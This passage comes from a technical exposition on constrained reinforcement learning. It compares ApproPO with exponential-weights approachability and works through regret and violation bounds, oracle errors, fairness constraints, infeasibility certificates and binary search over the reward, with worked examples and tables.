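In the earlier example, policy A has excess costs (0.3, −0.4) and policy B has (−0.4, 0.3). A's weighted excess minus B's is 0.7(θ₁ − θ₂), so the best response is B when the first weight is larger and A when the second is larger. If the weights are equal, the oracle returns A. The table shows seven rounds with exact oracles and η = 1. ApproPO may start from any permitted weights, and here both weights start at zero.

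| Round | ApproPO weights | ℓ∞ weights | Policy | Total excess so far | Maximum violation of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0.33, 0.33) | A | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.3, 0) | (0.45, 0.22) | B | (−0.1, −0.1) | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0.3) | (0.32, 0.32) | A | (0.2, −0.5) | 0.067 |
| 4 | (0.3, 0) | (0.43, 0.21) | B | (−0.2, −0.2) | 0 |
| 5 | (0, 0.3) | (0.31, 0.31) | A | (0.1, −0.6) | 0.02 |
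| 6 | (0.3, 0) | (0.42, 0.21) | B | (−0.3, −0.3) | 0 |
| 7 | (0, 0.3) | (0.30, 0.30) | A | (0, −0.7) | 0 |

Both versions choose the same policies here. In round 1 the weights are equal, so the oracle returns A, which exceeds the first limit by 0.3. Both updates then give the first constraint more weight, and the oracle returns B in round 2. The mixture now weights A and B equally and meets both limits.

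The two sets of weights differ in round 3. The running totals are both −0.1, so the exponential weights are equal and the tie-break selects A. ApproPO's update gives (0.3, 0) + (−0.4, 0.3) = (−0.1, 0.3), which the projection turns into (0, 0.3), so A is the best response without a tie. Either way, A makes up two-thirds of the mixture, and the mixture exceeds the first limit by 0.2/3, about 0.067.

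Each pair of A and B lowers both totals by 0.1. After six rounds, the slack is 0.3, just enough to allow another A. The seven-round mixture gives A a probability of 4/7, the highest that meets both limits, and its first cost is exactly 0.6. The mixture stays within both limits in all later rounds.

Every policy in this run, including the last, breaks one limit by 0.3, and ApproPO's weights keep switching between (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3). An algorithm that returned only its final policy would therefore fail here, however long it ran. Miryoosefi and colleagues compare ApproPO with reward constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), which runs a similar loop but updates the weights after each small training step and returns the last policy.

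The violation can also rise from one round to the next, as it does from 0 to 0.067 between rounds 2 and 3. A user can fix T in advance from the theoretical bound, or check the average of the vectors û₁, …, ûₜ after each round and stop when it is close enough to the allowed set. Miryoosefi and colleagues use the second rule in practice, which requires no extra training but is only as reliable as the estimates.

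When there is also an objective, a mixture that meets the limits may still be far from optimal. Agarwal et al. and Le et al. therefore use a stricter test based on the objective plus the weighted excess costs. They calculate the highest value of this sum that any permitted weights could give the current mixture, and the lowest value that any policy could achieve under the average of the past weights. The algorithm stops when the two values are close, because changing the weights or the policy would then make little difference. The second calculation requires an additional training run in every round.

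### When there are too many constraints to list

Both updates store one number per constraint, which is impractical when there are very many. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) considers a policy that distributes benefits among overlapping groups, such as people of a given race, gender and income. Each group should receive at least a minimum expected reward, so each group adds a constraint. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give about a million (2²⁰) combinations.

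Their algorithm keeps the same loop but replaces the list of weights with an optimisation oracle that finds the group with the lowest reward without checking every group. If the states are few enough to list, the algorithm records the rewards collected in each state, adds random noise to the totals, and puts all the weight on the group the oracle returns. Like entropy in the exponential update, the noise keeps the choice of group from depending too sharply on small differences. The number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups.

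Eaton and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for large state spaces, provided the groups are suitably structured, as combinations of attributes are. For arbitrary groups they use a simpler method called fictitious play, in which the policy is a best response to the average of the past weights and the weights are a best response to the current mixture. This method converges in the limit but has no useful guarantee for a finite number of rounds.

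### Other convex targets

ApproPO can also handle requirements that thresholds can't express, such as diversity, which means that the agent should spread its visits over many states. In one experiment, Miryoosefi and colleagues required the vector of visit probabilities to lie within a Euclidean distance of 0.12 of the uniform distribution over part of a grid. In their slides for the paper, they give another version, which sets a minimum for the entropy of the visits.

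Suppose we replace the costs with the fractions of time spent in each of three regions. The fractions sum to one, so their possible values form a triangle with the uniform distribution at its centre. The diversity requirement allows a small disc around the centre. A threshold on any weighted sum of the fractions cuts the triangle along a straight line, so finitely many thresholds leave a polygon rather than a disc.

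A mixture can satisfy this requirement with visits that are diverse across episodes but not within any of them, which may or may not be what the designer intended. For example, if three policies each stay in a different region, each is about 0.82 from uniform, but their even mixture is exactly uniform.

The distance formula behind ApproPO requires the target to be a cone, and a disc is not a cone, since doubling a vector in it can give one outside. Following Abernethy and colleagues, ApproPO turns a closed, bounded convex target S into a cone by adding a coordinate:

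1. Choose a constant κ > 0 and append it to every vector in S.
2. Let the new target be the set of all non-negative multiples of these longer vectors. If S is a disc, this is an ordinary circular or slanted cone with its tip at the origin, and S is its cross-section at height κ.
3. Append κ to each policy's vector of expected totals as well, for example by adding a cost of κ/L to every step of an episode of length L.

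A policy's longer vector lies in the cone exactly when its original vector lies in S, so the algorithm can run as before with one more coordinate. This coordinate adds the same cost to every policy, so it does not change the best response.

The new coordinate lets the algorithm use half-spaces whose boundaries do not pass through the origin. We write the longer weight vector as (θ, −b). A vector is permitted if and only if θ·s − bκ ≤ 0 for every s in S, so the half-space θ·x ≤ bκ contains the whole target. The update learns both the direction θ and the position of the boundary.

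Adding a coordinate distorts distances, because the nearest point of the cone may be at a different height. If R is the length of the longest vector in S, an argument with similar triangles shows that

distance to S ≤ (√(R² + κ²) / κ) × distance to the cone.

With R = 1, the factor is about 1.41 for κ = 1 and 1.02 for κ = 5. Miryoosefi and colleagues set κ = R/√(2δ), which keeps the factor below 1 + δ for any chosen δ > 0. But a larger κ makes the vectors longer, which increases the regret and therefore the number of rounds needed. They used κ = 20 in their experiments.

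The algorithm also has to project onto the new cone, which requires only a way to project onto S. The cone's cross-section at height α is a copy of S scaled by α/κ, so rescaling a projection onto S gives the nearest point at that height. A one-dimensional search then finds the best height. This search is easy because the distance is convex in α. Subtracting the nearest point in the cone from the original vector gives the direction of the violation. If the result is longer than 1, the algorithm shortens it to length 1 to complete the projection onto the permitted weights.

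According to *Conic-Lifting for Learning-rate-free Convex Optimization* (2026), Blackwell added a dimension in 1954 to derive a low-regret algorithm from approachability, and Kwon later extended the conversion from regret to approachability beyond Euclidean distance.

### Accepting a good enough policy

Finding a nearly optimal policy in every round takes a lot of computation, and the feasibility problem does not require it. The proof only uses the fact that θₜ·u(πₜ) is at most zero, so any policy with this property is sufficient.

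Miryoosefi and colleagues therefore define a weaker positive-response oracle. Given θ, if some policy has a weighted excess of at most zero, the oracle must return a policy with a weighted excess of at most ε₀. Otherwise, it may return anything. The name refers to the reward −θ·u, which should be positive or at least close to zero. The thresholds matter here because they determine where zero lies. In round 4 of the example, with ℓ∞ weights of about (0.43, 0.21), A has a weighted excess of 0.04 and B has −0.11, so the oracle can return B but not A if ε₀ is small.

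Replacing the best-response oracle with this one leaves the bound for feasible problems unchanged. ApproPO now also checks the estimated weighted excess in each round and reports that the problem is infeasible if the excess is above ε₀ + ε₁. But it no longer guarantees coming as close as possible to the target when no mixture can reach it.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can serve as a positive-response oracle if it stops early. During training, it tracks the average reward over the last n episodes and returns the current policy once this average rises above a small negative tolerance. The same n episodes provide the cost estimates, so the algorithm requires no separate estimation step. But if the policy changed during those episodes, the average doesn't describe the final policy accurately. Miryoosefi and colleagues suggest returning a mixture of the policies from those n episodes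 instead.

The algorithm also keeps a cache of every policy found so far and its estimated cost vector. When the weights change, it first calculates the weighted excess of each cached policy, which takes one short sum per policy. If one of them is good enough, the algorithm reuses it without training. Otherwise, it starts training from the cached policy with the highest reward under the new weights, which is usually faster than starting from scratch.

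In the two-policy example, only the first two rounds would require training, because either A or B is good enough in every later round. In the grid-world test, 2,000 rounds required at most 61 training runs. Each time the algorithm reuses a policy, that policy counts again in the average, so its probability in the final mixture grows.

The cache also helps with optimising an objective by bisection. The feasibility problems in the search differ only in the threshold on the objective, and each policy's expected costs stay the same. The algorithm can therefore keep its cached policies and estimates from one problem to the next, and needs new training only when no cached policy is good enough for the current weights and threshold.

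## How the violation bound depends on rounds, episode length and number of constraints

Suppose some mixture meets every threshold, and each of the d costs lies between 0 and 1 at every step. With exponential weights, the mixture that the algorithm returns after T rounds satisfies

maximum violation ≤ L√(2 ln(d + 1) / T) + ε₀ + 2ε₁,

where ε₀ and ε₁ are the errors of the best-response and estimation oracles. The number of constraints has little effect here, since going from 100 constraints to 10,000 only doubles the number of rounds needed. The published bound for ApproPO has √d in place of the logarithm, and Dann and colleagues give this difference as a reason to work with the maximum violation in CMDPs.

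### The proof for a feasible problem

The proof extends the earlier regret argument to oracles that make errors. Let uₜ be the true excess-cost vector of the policy from round t, and let ûₜ be the estimate of uₜ. Each maximum below is over non-negative weights θ that sum to at most one, and each sum is over the T rounds.

1. The maximum violation of the mixture equals max_θ (1/T) Σ θ·uₜ, because the mixture's excess-cost vector is the average of its members' vectors.
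2. This is at most max_θ (1/T) Σ θ·ûₜ + ε₁. Each entry of ûₜ is within ε₁ of the true value and the weights sum to at most one, so replacing true costs with estimates changes a weighted sum by at most ε₁.
3. By the definition of regret, the last expression equals Regret/T + (1/T) Σ θₜ·ûₜ + ε₁.
4. Going back from estimates to true costs adds another ε₁, which gives at most Regret/T + (1/T) Σ θₜ·uₜ + 2ε₁.
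5. Feasibility makes each θₜ·uₜ at most ε₀. As before, some policy has a weighted excess of at most zero, and the oracle's policy is at most ε₀ worse than the best one. The total is therefore at most Regret/T + ε₀ + 2ε₁.

The estimation error counts twice because it can hide part of the final mixture's violation and can also lead the algorithm to put weight on the wrong constraints.

The rest of the proof bounds the regret of exponential weights. Let Uₜ,ᵢ be the running total of the estimated excess on constraint i, and let

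Wₜ = 1 + Σᵢ exp(η Uₜ,ᵢ).

W_t is the denominator in the formula for the weights in round t + 1. All running totals start at zero, so W₀ = d + 1. Let M be the largest positive running total after T rounds, or zero if none is positive. Then W_T is at least exp(ηM), because the sum includes exp(ηM) when M is positive and the padding coordinate's 1 when M is zero.

In each round, W grows by the factor Σᵢ θₜ,ᵢ exp(η ûₜ,ᵢ), where the sum includes the padding coordinate. This is a weighted average of exponentials. A standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma says that if some numbers lie in an interval of width R, the logarithm of the average of exp(η × number) is at most η times their average plus η²R²/8. The estimated excesses lie between −L and L, so R is 2L and

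ln Wₜ − ln Wₜ₋₁ ≤ η θₜ·ûₜ + η²L²/2.

Adding up the rounds and using ln W_T ≥ ηM gives

Regret = M − Σ θₜ·ûₜ ≤ ln(d + 1)/η + ηL²T/2.

The step size η = √(2 ln(d + 1)/T) / L makes the two terms equal, and their sum is L√(2T ln(d + 1)). Dividing by T gives the first term of the bound.

The number of constraints enters only through the starting value of W. The worst constraint isn't known in advance, so the algorithm spreads its initial weight over d + 1 coordinates, and later concentrating that weight on one of them adds ln(d + 1)/η to the regret bound. Dann and colleagues' proof gives a bound with a slightly larger constant, 2L√(log(d + 1)/T), which doubles the number of rounds needed. If all thresholds are equal, the excesses lie in an interval of width L instead of 2L, so the regret bound halves and a quarter as many rounds are enough.

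### Episode length and oracle errors

For a fixed number of rounds, the bound grows in proportion to the episode length L, so the bound on violation per step does not depend on L. Keeping the total violation within a fixed limit, however, requires a number of rounds that grows with L². With 100 constraints and episodes of 1,000 steps, a guarantee of at most one unit of excess cost requires about 9.2 million rounds.

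However, L appears in the proof only as the largest possible total cost. If a crash has cost 1 and ends the episode, the total cost of crashes cannot exceed 1, regardless of the maximum episode length. When all the costs are like this, 1 replaces L in the bound. With 100 such costs, about 920 rounds are enough to keep every event's probability no more than 0.1 above its limit. If the costs have very different ranges, the algorithm can divide each cost's excess by that cost's range, and the bound then applies to violations as a share of the range.

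More rounds reduce the regret term but not the oracle errors. Suppose L is 100, there are 10 constraints, and the target is a maximum violation of 5. With perfect oracles, about 1,900 rounds are enough. If ε₀ and ε₁ are both 1, the errors add 3 to the bound, so the regret term must fall to 2, which takes about 12,000 rounds. If both errors are 2, no number of rounds guarantees a violation of at most 5.

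### ApproPO's bound

Miryoosefi and colleagues prove a theorem of the same form for Euclidean distance. In their setting, a factor γ discounts each later step, and B is the maximum Euclidean length of a single step's cost vector. After T rounds,

distance ≤ smallest achievable distance + (B/(1 − γ) + ε₁)/√T + ε₀ + 2ε₁.

In a feasible problem, the smallest achievable distance is zero. A vector of d costs between 0 and 1 can have length √d, and L takes the place of 1/(1 − γ) when episodes have L steps without discounting. The bound becomes

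distance ≤ (L√d + ε₁)/√T + ε₀ + 2ε₁.

The same five steps prove it, using weights of Euclidean length at most 1. Only the regret changes. Let θ be the best fixed weights in hindsight, and let G be the maximum length of ûₜ. One step of online gradient ascent changes the squared distance to θ as follows:

‖θₜ₊₁ − θ‖² ≤ ‖θₜ − θ‖² − 2η(θ − θₜ)·ûₜ + η²G².

If the weights start at zero, the initial squared distance is at most 1, and summing over the rounds gives a regret of at most 1/(2η) + ηG²T/2. Setting η = 1/(G√T) makes this bound G√T. The true excess-cost vector has length at most L√d, and an estimate can be longer by up to ε₁, so G = L√d + ε₁.

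(The published proof allows any starting weights and takes the permitted weights to be at most 1 apart. That is wrong for ordinary thresholds, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) are √2 apart. The constant is correct if the weights start at zero, and from any other start it rises by at most half.)

The table compares how many rounds each bound requires for a maximum violation of 0.1L, assuming perfect oracles. The ApproPO entries rely on the fact that the maximum violation never exceeds the Euclidean distance.

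| Constraints d | Exponential weights, 200 ln(d + 1) | ApproPO, 100d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 100 |
| 10 | 480 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 920 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,380 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,840 | 1,000,000 |

ApproPO has the smaller figure for one constraint and a slightly smaller one for two. Many benchmark tasks have only a few constraints, and the difference between the algorithms matters little in those tasks. For a violation of 0.01L, every figure in the table is 100 times larger.

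### Fairness and the number of constraints

Requiring similar treatment of several groups can easily produce hundreds or thousands of constraints. The earlier fairness example had one constraint for each pair of groups. If the difference has to be small in both directions, each pair needs two inequalities, so g groups produce g(g − 1) constraints.

A designer can also compare each group with the overall average, as Agarwal and colleagues do for classifiers. This takes only 2g inequalities, but two groups that are each within 0.05 of the average can differ by 0.1, so enforcing a given limit on the difference between groups requires a tolerance half that size.

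| Groups | Compared with | Constraints | Rounds, exponential weights | Rounds, ApproPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | each other | 380 | 1,190 | 38,000 |
| 20 | the average | 40 | 740 | 4,000 |
| 100 | each other | 9,900 | 1,840 | 990,000 |
| 100 | the average | 200 | 1,060 | 20,000 |

The target is again 0.1L. The figures for ApproPO are somewhat pessimistic, because the groups cannot all differ by the full L at once. Allowing for this roughly halves the pairwise figures, but the gap is still large. With exponential weights, the choice between the two formulations changes the number of rounds by less than a factor of two, so it can be based on what fairness should mean.

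For the overlapping groups of Eaton and colleagues, where 20 yes-or-no attributes give about a million constraints, the exponential-weights bound requires about 2,800 rounds.

### When the Euclidean bound is better

The table of rounds compares the algorithms by maximum violation, but ApproPO bounds the Euclidean distance, which is at least as large. Dividing this distance by √d gives the root-mean-square violation, with satisfied constraints counted as zero. ApproPO's bound on this average is L/√T, which does not depend on d. The exponential-weights bound implies a bound of L√(2 ln(d + 1)/T), which is about three times as large for 100 constraints.

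ApproPO can also have the better bound on the maximum violation if the cost vectors are short. Suppose a robot moves between 100 rooms and may spend at most 2 percent of an episode in each. It is in one room at a time, so the expected times in the rooms add up to the episode length L, and the vector of these times has length at most L, instead of the general limit of 10L. Subtracting the thresholds leaves this length unchanged because the times always add up to L. ApproPO's bound reaches 0.1L after 100 rounds, while the bound for exponential weights takes about 230 rounds, even with the better constant for equal thresholds. The √d in the general comparison comes from policies that can incur high costs on many constraints at once.

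Whether √d appears explicitly in a bound also depends on the choice of units. Miryoosefi and Jin assume that each step's return vector has Euclidean length at most 1, so the limit on its length does not grow with the number of constraints. To put 100 costs between 0 and 1 into this form, one may have to divide them all by 10. A violation of 0.1L in the original units then becomes 0.01L, and reaching it takes 100 times as many rounds. In a footnote to their table of results, they warn that earlier papers used other normalisations.

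The treatment of estimation error, by contrast, makes the published comparison too favorable to ApproPO. Both bounds contain 2ε₁, but ε₁ is the error per constraint in the exponential-weights bound and the Euclidean norm of the whole error vector in ApproPO's. If the estimates for 100 constraints are each off by 0.005L, the error term is 0.01L for exponential weights and can be 0.1L for ApproPO, which is the entire target in the table.

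### Earlier logarithmic bounds

Le and colleagues used exponential weights for constrained reinforcement learning in 2019, in an algorithm they derived from a two-player game between policies and weights. They noted that its regret grows with √(log d), compared with √d for gradient descent. Dann and colleagues describe earlier approachability methods for CMDPs as relying exclusively on Euclidean geometry, but that description doesn't cover this algorithm, which wasn't presented as an approachability method.

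Their theorem concerns the gap between the two values in their stopping test, which measures how much a change of weights or policy could still improve the result. If B is the limit on the total weight and L the largest possible total cost, the gap falls to ω within

16B²L² ln(d + 1)/ω² rounds.

A lemma in their appendix converts this into a maximum violation of at most 2(C + ω)/B, where C is the largest possible value of the objective. (The paper's final theorem has C + BL in place of C, apparently by mistake, which would leave a violation of 2L however large B is.)

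In a pure feasibility problem C is zero, and combining the two results gives

maximum violation ≤ 8L√(ln(d + 1)/T).

The bound of Le and colleagues already had the same dependence on rounds, episode length and number of constraints as the approachability bound. Its constant is about 5.7 times larger, so guaranteeing the same violation takes 32 times as many rounds. The approachability analysis adds a shorter proof and a better constant for the feasibility problem.

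The objective has a larger effect on the number of rounds. Suppose the violation and the loss in the objective must both be at most εL, and the objective lies between 0 and L. The lemma then requires B to be about 2/ε, and the number of rounds grows like 64 ln(d + 1)/ε⁴. For ε = 0.1 and 100 constraints, the exact figure is about 3.6 million. The bisection method treats the objective as one more constraint and solves a few feasibility problems, each of which needs about 2 ln(d + 2)/ε² rounds. Its worst-case guarantee is therefore much better, although the stopping test may end a run long before the worst case.

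Logarithmic dependence appeared even earlier in related problems. In apprenticeship learning, an agent tries to match an expert whose reward is an unknown weighted sum of k features. Researchers showed in 2008 that a multiplicative update of the weights needs a number of rounds proportional to log k, about k times fewer than the previous method. Fair classification has the same dependence. *FIFA* (2022), which adapts the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues to imbalanced data, limits the number of iterations to 4ρ²B² log(K + 1)/ν² for K constraints, where ν is the accuracy and ρ reflects the size of possible violations.

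### Removing the number of constraints from the rate

A bound that grows logarithmically with the number of constraints is useless when that number is infinite, and even a finite list can be too long to store. Dann and colleagues' main contribution is a reduction for such cases that replaces the list of payoffs with a shorter vector that determines all of them.

In a CMDP, the occupancy measure q can serve as this vector. Its entries add up to L, so each excess cost is a weighted sum of them:

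uᵢ = Σ qₕ(s, a) (gᵢ(s, a) − cᵢ/L).

All the constraints depend on the same q, however many there are, so the maximum violation is a function of q alone. Dann and colleagues call this kind of function a pseudonorm. It behaves like the length of a vector in most ways, but it can be zero for a nonzero vector and can differ between a vector and its negative.

The algorithm then no longer needs a weight for every constraint, because a weighted combination of the costs is a single cost function, with one number for each step, state and action. The algorithm updates this function directly and keeps it within the set of functions that some permitted weights could produce. With a gradient update, the regret depends on the lengths of the cost functions and payoff vectors, not on the number of constraints.

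In the general theorem, the learner's choice has n coordinates, the opponent's has m, and the regret is of order λnm√T, where λ is the largest coefficient in any payoff. One application is swap regret, which compares a player's results with those under every rule that maps each action i to an action j. With K actions there are K^K such rules, or ten billion for K = 10. The reduction makes the problem manageable because the computer can find the worst rule by treating each action separately. Dann and colleagues also apply it to a problem with infinitely many comparisons. In some cases, including swap regret, a different regulariser recovers the √(log d) rate without a list of d weights.

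They leave the reduction out of their CMDP analysis, to make it easier to compare the result with earlier work. It would rarely improve the rate there anyway. Suppose there are S possible states at each step and A actions. Each constraint's adjusted cost function has SAL entries between −1 and 1, so its length is at most √(SAL). The occupancy measure has length at most √L, because its entries are at most 1 and add up to L. Gradient ascent from zero then gives

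maximum violation ≤ L√(SA/T).

The reduction's bound has SA where the exponential-weights bound has 2 ln(d + 1). With only ten states per step and four actions, the reduction gives a better bound only if there are more than about 485 million constraints. The algorithm would also have to estimate how often each policy visits every state and action, instead of estimating d costs. For a robot that acts on camera images, this would require the long list of states that approachability methods avoid.

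### Lower bounds and faster rates

The theorems so far establish how many rounds are sufficient. Problems in which every small mixture breaks some limit show how many are necessary.

Suppose the agent picks one of d options at the start of an L-step episode, and option i costs 1 per step on constraint i and nothing on the others. Each threshold is L/d, so the only feasible mixture gives all d options equal probability. After T rounds, the algorithm's mixture contains at most T options, so at least one has probability 1/T or more. The maximum violation is therefore at least L(1/T − 1/d). With 100 constraints, reducing the maximum violation to 0.1L takes at least ten rounds, far fewer than the 920 in the table.

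Random costs give a much stronger lower bound. Take a large number of policies, and let a fair coin decide whether each policy costs 0 or L on each constraint. Set every threshold slightly above L/2. An even mixture of all the policies has costs very close to L/2, so the problem is feasible. An even mixture of only T policies averages T coin flips for each constraint, and such an average typically misses L/2 by about L/(2√T). The worst of d such averages is higher, at about

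L√(ln d/(2T)) above L/2.

When the number of constraints d is much larger than the number of rounds T, every choice of T policies leaves a violation of this order. The upper bound for equal thresholds is almost the same, L√(ln(d + 1)/(2T)). Exponential weights are therefore close to the best possible in this case, and no other way of choosing the policies could improve the rate, because the limit comes from the size of the mixture.

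This argument doesn't apply to runs with more rounds than constraints, since a mixture of d + 1 deterministic policies is enough to satisfy the constraints exactly. Such runs may converge faster because the costs in a CMDP are fixed.

Slack is one source of speed. Suppose some mixture meets every threshold with a margin of ζ, and the oracles are exact. A best response then has a weighted excess of at most −ζ times the total weight on the real constraints, where the earlier proof used only that it was at most zero. This negative term can cancel the growth of W:

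1. Set η = ζ/(2L²), which makes the growth term η²L²/2 equal to ηζ/4.
2. If the real constraints hold at least a quarter of the weight, then ηθₜ·uₜ is at most −ηζ/4, so W does not grow.
3. If they hold less than a quarter, W is below 4/3, and a single round cannot raise it above 2.2.

With two or more constraints, W therefore never exceeds its starting value of d + 1. Hence no running total exceeds ln(d + 1)/η, and

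maximum violation ≤ 2L² ln(d + 1)/(ζT).

The violation now falls like 1/T instead of 1/√T, and the new bound is smaller than the general one when the target violation is below the slack ζ. With 100 constraints and a slack of 0.05L, reaching a violation of 0.01L takes about 18,000 rounds instead of 92,000. The designer has to know a lower bound on the slack to choose η, and the advantage is lost if that bound is far below the true slack.

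In the two-policy example, where the slack is 0.05, no running total exceeded 0.3 and the violation disappeared permanently after seven rounds, whereas the general bound for seven rounds is 0.56. Worst-case figures can therefore be far too high for an easy problem, which is a reason to monitor the estimated violation during a run.

An algorithm can also converge faster by changing the probabilities of policies it has already found. If it weights all policies evenly, it can correct an early mistake only by adding more policies to dilute it. In apprenticeship learning, researchers have modified an older method so that it can also take weight away from earlier policies. They proved that the error then shrinks geometrically, so reaching an error of ε takes a number of rounds proportional to log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε². The constant in this rate depends on the shape of the set of achievable cost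 vectors and can be very large. It must be large in problems like the coin-flip example, where no mixture of a few policies comes close to feasibility.

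## What the feasibility assumptions do

The bound in the previous section assumes that some mixture of policies meets every threshold. If none does, the algorithm still finds a mixture whose violation is close to the smallest achievable. If some mixture meets every threshold with slack, the algorithm can find one with no violation. When there is also a reward to maximise, slack limits how much extra reward a mixture can gain by slightly violating the constraints.

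### A feasible mixture is enough

The proof uses feasibility only once, to show that a best response has a weighted excess of at most zero for any weights θ. The regret bound and the handling of oracle errors do not depend on feasibility.

No single policy has to be feasible. In the running example, policies A and B each break a limit, but their weighted excesses average −0.05(θ₁ + θ₂), which is never positive. So for every θ, at least one of the two policies has a weighted excess of at most zero.

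The feasible mixture must consist of policies the oracle can return. Miryoosefi and colleagues state their results for a given set of candidate policies, such as all deterministic policies in a small problem. If the candidates are the policies a neural network of a certain size can represent, a problem may be infeasible for that network but feasible for a larger one.

As with Blackwell's half-space condition, the converse also holds: an infeasible problem always has some θ that gives every policy a positive weighted excess.

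### The smallest achievable violation

If the designer lowers the thresholds in the example from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.4), the excess-cost vectors become (0.4, −0.3) for A and (−0.3, 0.4) for B. The even mixture then exceeds both thresholds by 0.05.

No other mixture has a smaller maximum violation. With θ = (½, ½), the weighted excess is the average of the two excesses. It is 0.05 for both A and B, so it is 0.05 for every mixture of them. The larger excess is at least the average, so every mixture violates some limit by at least 0.05.

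Weights like these are an infeasibility certificate, a short proof that no mixture can meet the thresholds. They also show that the thresholds are too low in total. Each policy's two costs add up to 1, but the thresholds add up to only 0.9, so the designer has to raise the thresholds' sum by at least 0.1.

Any non-negative weights that sum to one give a lower bound on the violation in this way. By the minimax theorem, the best of these lower bounds equals the smallest achievable maximum violation, v. In the proof, a best response then has a weighted excess of at most v + ε₀ instead of ε₀, and the bound becomes

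maximum violation ≤ v + L√(2 ln(d + 1) / T) + ε₀ + 2ε₁.

The algorithm does not require the value of v, or even information about whether the problem is feasible. In the example, it alternates between A and B, starting with A. The maximum violation after T rounds is exactly 0.05 if T is even and 0.05 + 0.35/T if T is odd.

The choice between maximum violation and Euclidean distance matters more in infeasible problems, where the two versions of the algorithm can aim for different mixtures. In feasible problems, they aim for the same set of mixtures. Suppose two policies have excess-cost vectors (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.1). The mixture with the smallest maximum violation exceeds both limits by 0.075. The mixture with the smallest Euclidean distance exceeds the first by 0.03 and the second by 0.09. If the constraints protect different groups of people, this choice determines how much of the unavoidable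 violation affects each group.

### Reporting infeasibility

With a positive-response oracle, ApproPO reports infeasibility when a policy's estimated weighted excess is above ε₀ + ε₁. This cannot happen in a feasible problem, because the oracle would return a policy with a weighted excess of at most ε₀, and the estimate adds at most ε₁. The weights at that point are a certificate of infeasibility.

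The thresholds are again (0.5, 0.4), with exact oracles, 100 planned rounds and the step size from the theory, which is 0.2 here. ApproPO starts with zero weights, which A and B raise in turn. In round 21 the weights are (0.2, 0.26), and the weighted excess is 0.002 for A and 0.044 for B. Both are positive, so ApproPO reports infeasibility. With exponential weights, the same test would detect infeasibility in round 1, because the starting weights (⅓, ⅓) are already a certificate.

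Oracle errors can prevent ApproPO from detecting a small infeasibility. The smallest achievable Euclidean distance in this example is 0.071, and no permitted weights give both policies a weighted excess above that. If ε₀ + ε₁ is larger than 0.071, ApproPO may never report the problem, so the absence of a report does not prove feasibility. Miryoosefi and colleagues prove that the algorithm either reports infeasibility or returns a mixture that satisfies the usual bound, so a report is certain only when the smallest achievable distance is larger than that bound.

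In practice, they also stop when the reinforcement learning algorithm has run for too long without reaching a non-negative reward, and call the problem "empirically infeasible". This is weaker evidence of infeasibility, since training may have failed to find a good policy.

### Infeasible targets in games

Yu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL*, extend the idea of a smallest achievable distance to episodic games with an opponent. They argue that people choose a target set to suit an application and have no reason to expect it to be approachable.

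They call a target set W δ-approachable if the agent can come within δ of every half-space that contains W. More exactly, for every direction θ of length 1, the agent has a policy that keeps the expected value of θ·u, whatever the opponent does, to at most

(the largest value of θ·x for x in W) + δ.

Equivalently, the set of all points within δ of W is approachable. Without an opponent, as in a CMDP, the smallest possible δ is the smallest achievable Euclidean distance to W, which is 0.071 in the example.

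After K episodes, the distance from the average return vector to W is at most δ plus a term that shrinks like 1/√K. The agent does not need to know δ to run the algorithm.

When there is an opponent, δ describes the worst case, so the agent might get closer against a weak one. One could instead compare the agent with the best response to what the opponent actually did. Yu and colleagues rejected this standard because it is computationally intractable in these games, even with a single reward.

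### Slack turns a small violation into none

Suppose now that some mixture meets every threshold with a margin of at least ζ > 0. This is Slater's condition, which is a standard assumption in constrained optimisation. The designer can then subtract ζ from every threshold before running the algorithm. The tightened problem is still feasible, so the usual bound applies to it, and a mixture that exceeds the tightened thresholds by no more than ζ meets the original ones. There is thus no violation of the original thresholds once

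L√(2 ln(d + 1) / T) + ε₀ + 2ε₁ ≤ ζ.

With exact oracles, this takes at most 2L² ln(d + 1)/ζ² rounds. In the original example, L is 1, d is 2 and ζ is 0.05, so the bound is about 880 rounds. In the actual run, the algorithm alternates between A and B under the tightened thresholds (0.55, 0.45), and the mixture satisfies the original limits from round 6 onward.

Oracle errors use up part of the slack. If ε₀ and ε₁ are both 0.01 in this example, they use 0.03 of the 0.05 slack, and the bound requires about 5,500 rounds. If they are both 0.02, no number of rounds guarantees zero violation.

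The earlier 1/T bound for problems with slack does not reduce the number of rounds, because it applies only if some slack remains after tightening. The best split is to tighten by ζ/2 and keep ζ/2 as slack, which takes 8L² ln(d + 1)/ζ² rounds, four times as many as the general bound requires.

One might expect the designer to need the value of ζ, since tightening by more than ζ makes the problem infeasible. For the pure feasibility problem with a best-response oracle, this turns out not to matter. If the designer tightens every threshold by some Δ larger than ζ, the smallest achievable violation of the tightened thresholds is Δ − ζ. The algorithm comes close to this value, and a mixture that exceeds the tightened thresholds by Δ − ζ meets the original ones with a margin of ζ. The infeasible thresholds (0.5, 0.4) are an example, because they are the original ones tightened by 0.1. The mixture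 that violates them least, the even mixture of A and B, has the largest possible margin under the original thresholds. (Δ should not exceed the smallest threshold, because the excesses could then be larger than L.)

The same run gives an estimate of ζ. The even mixture achieves a margin of 0.05, and the certificate (½, ½) shows that no larger margin is possible.

### Searching for the best reward

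Most applications also have a reward to maximise. Suppose that A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, with the original thresholds (0.6, 0.5). A mixture that draws A with probability w earns w on average. The first threshold limits w to at most 4/7, so the best feasible reward is 4/7, or about 0.571.

Binary search finds this value by solving a series of feasibility problems, each with the extra constraint that the reward be at least m:

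1. Start with an interval that contains the best reward, here from 0 to 1.
2. Set m to the midpoint, and run the approachability algorithm with the extra constraint.
3. Estimate the costs and reward of the resulting mixture. If it nearly satisfies all the constraints, continue with the upper half of the interval. If not, continue with the lower half.
4. Stop when the interval is short enough.

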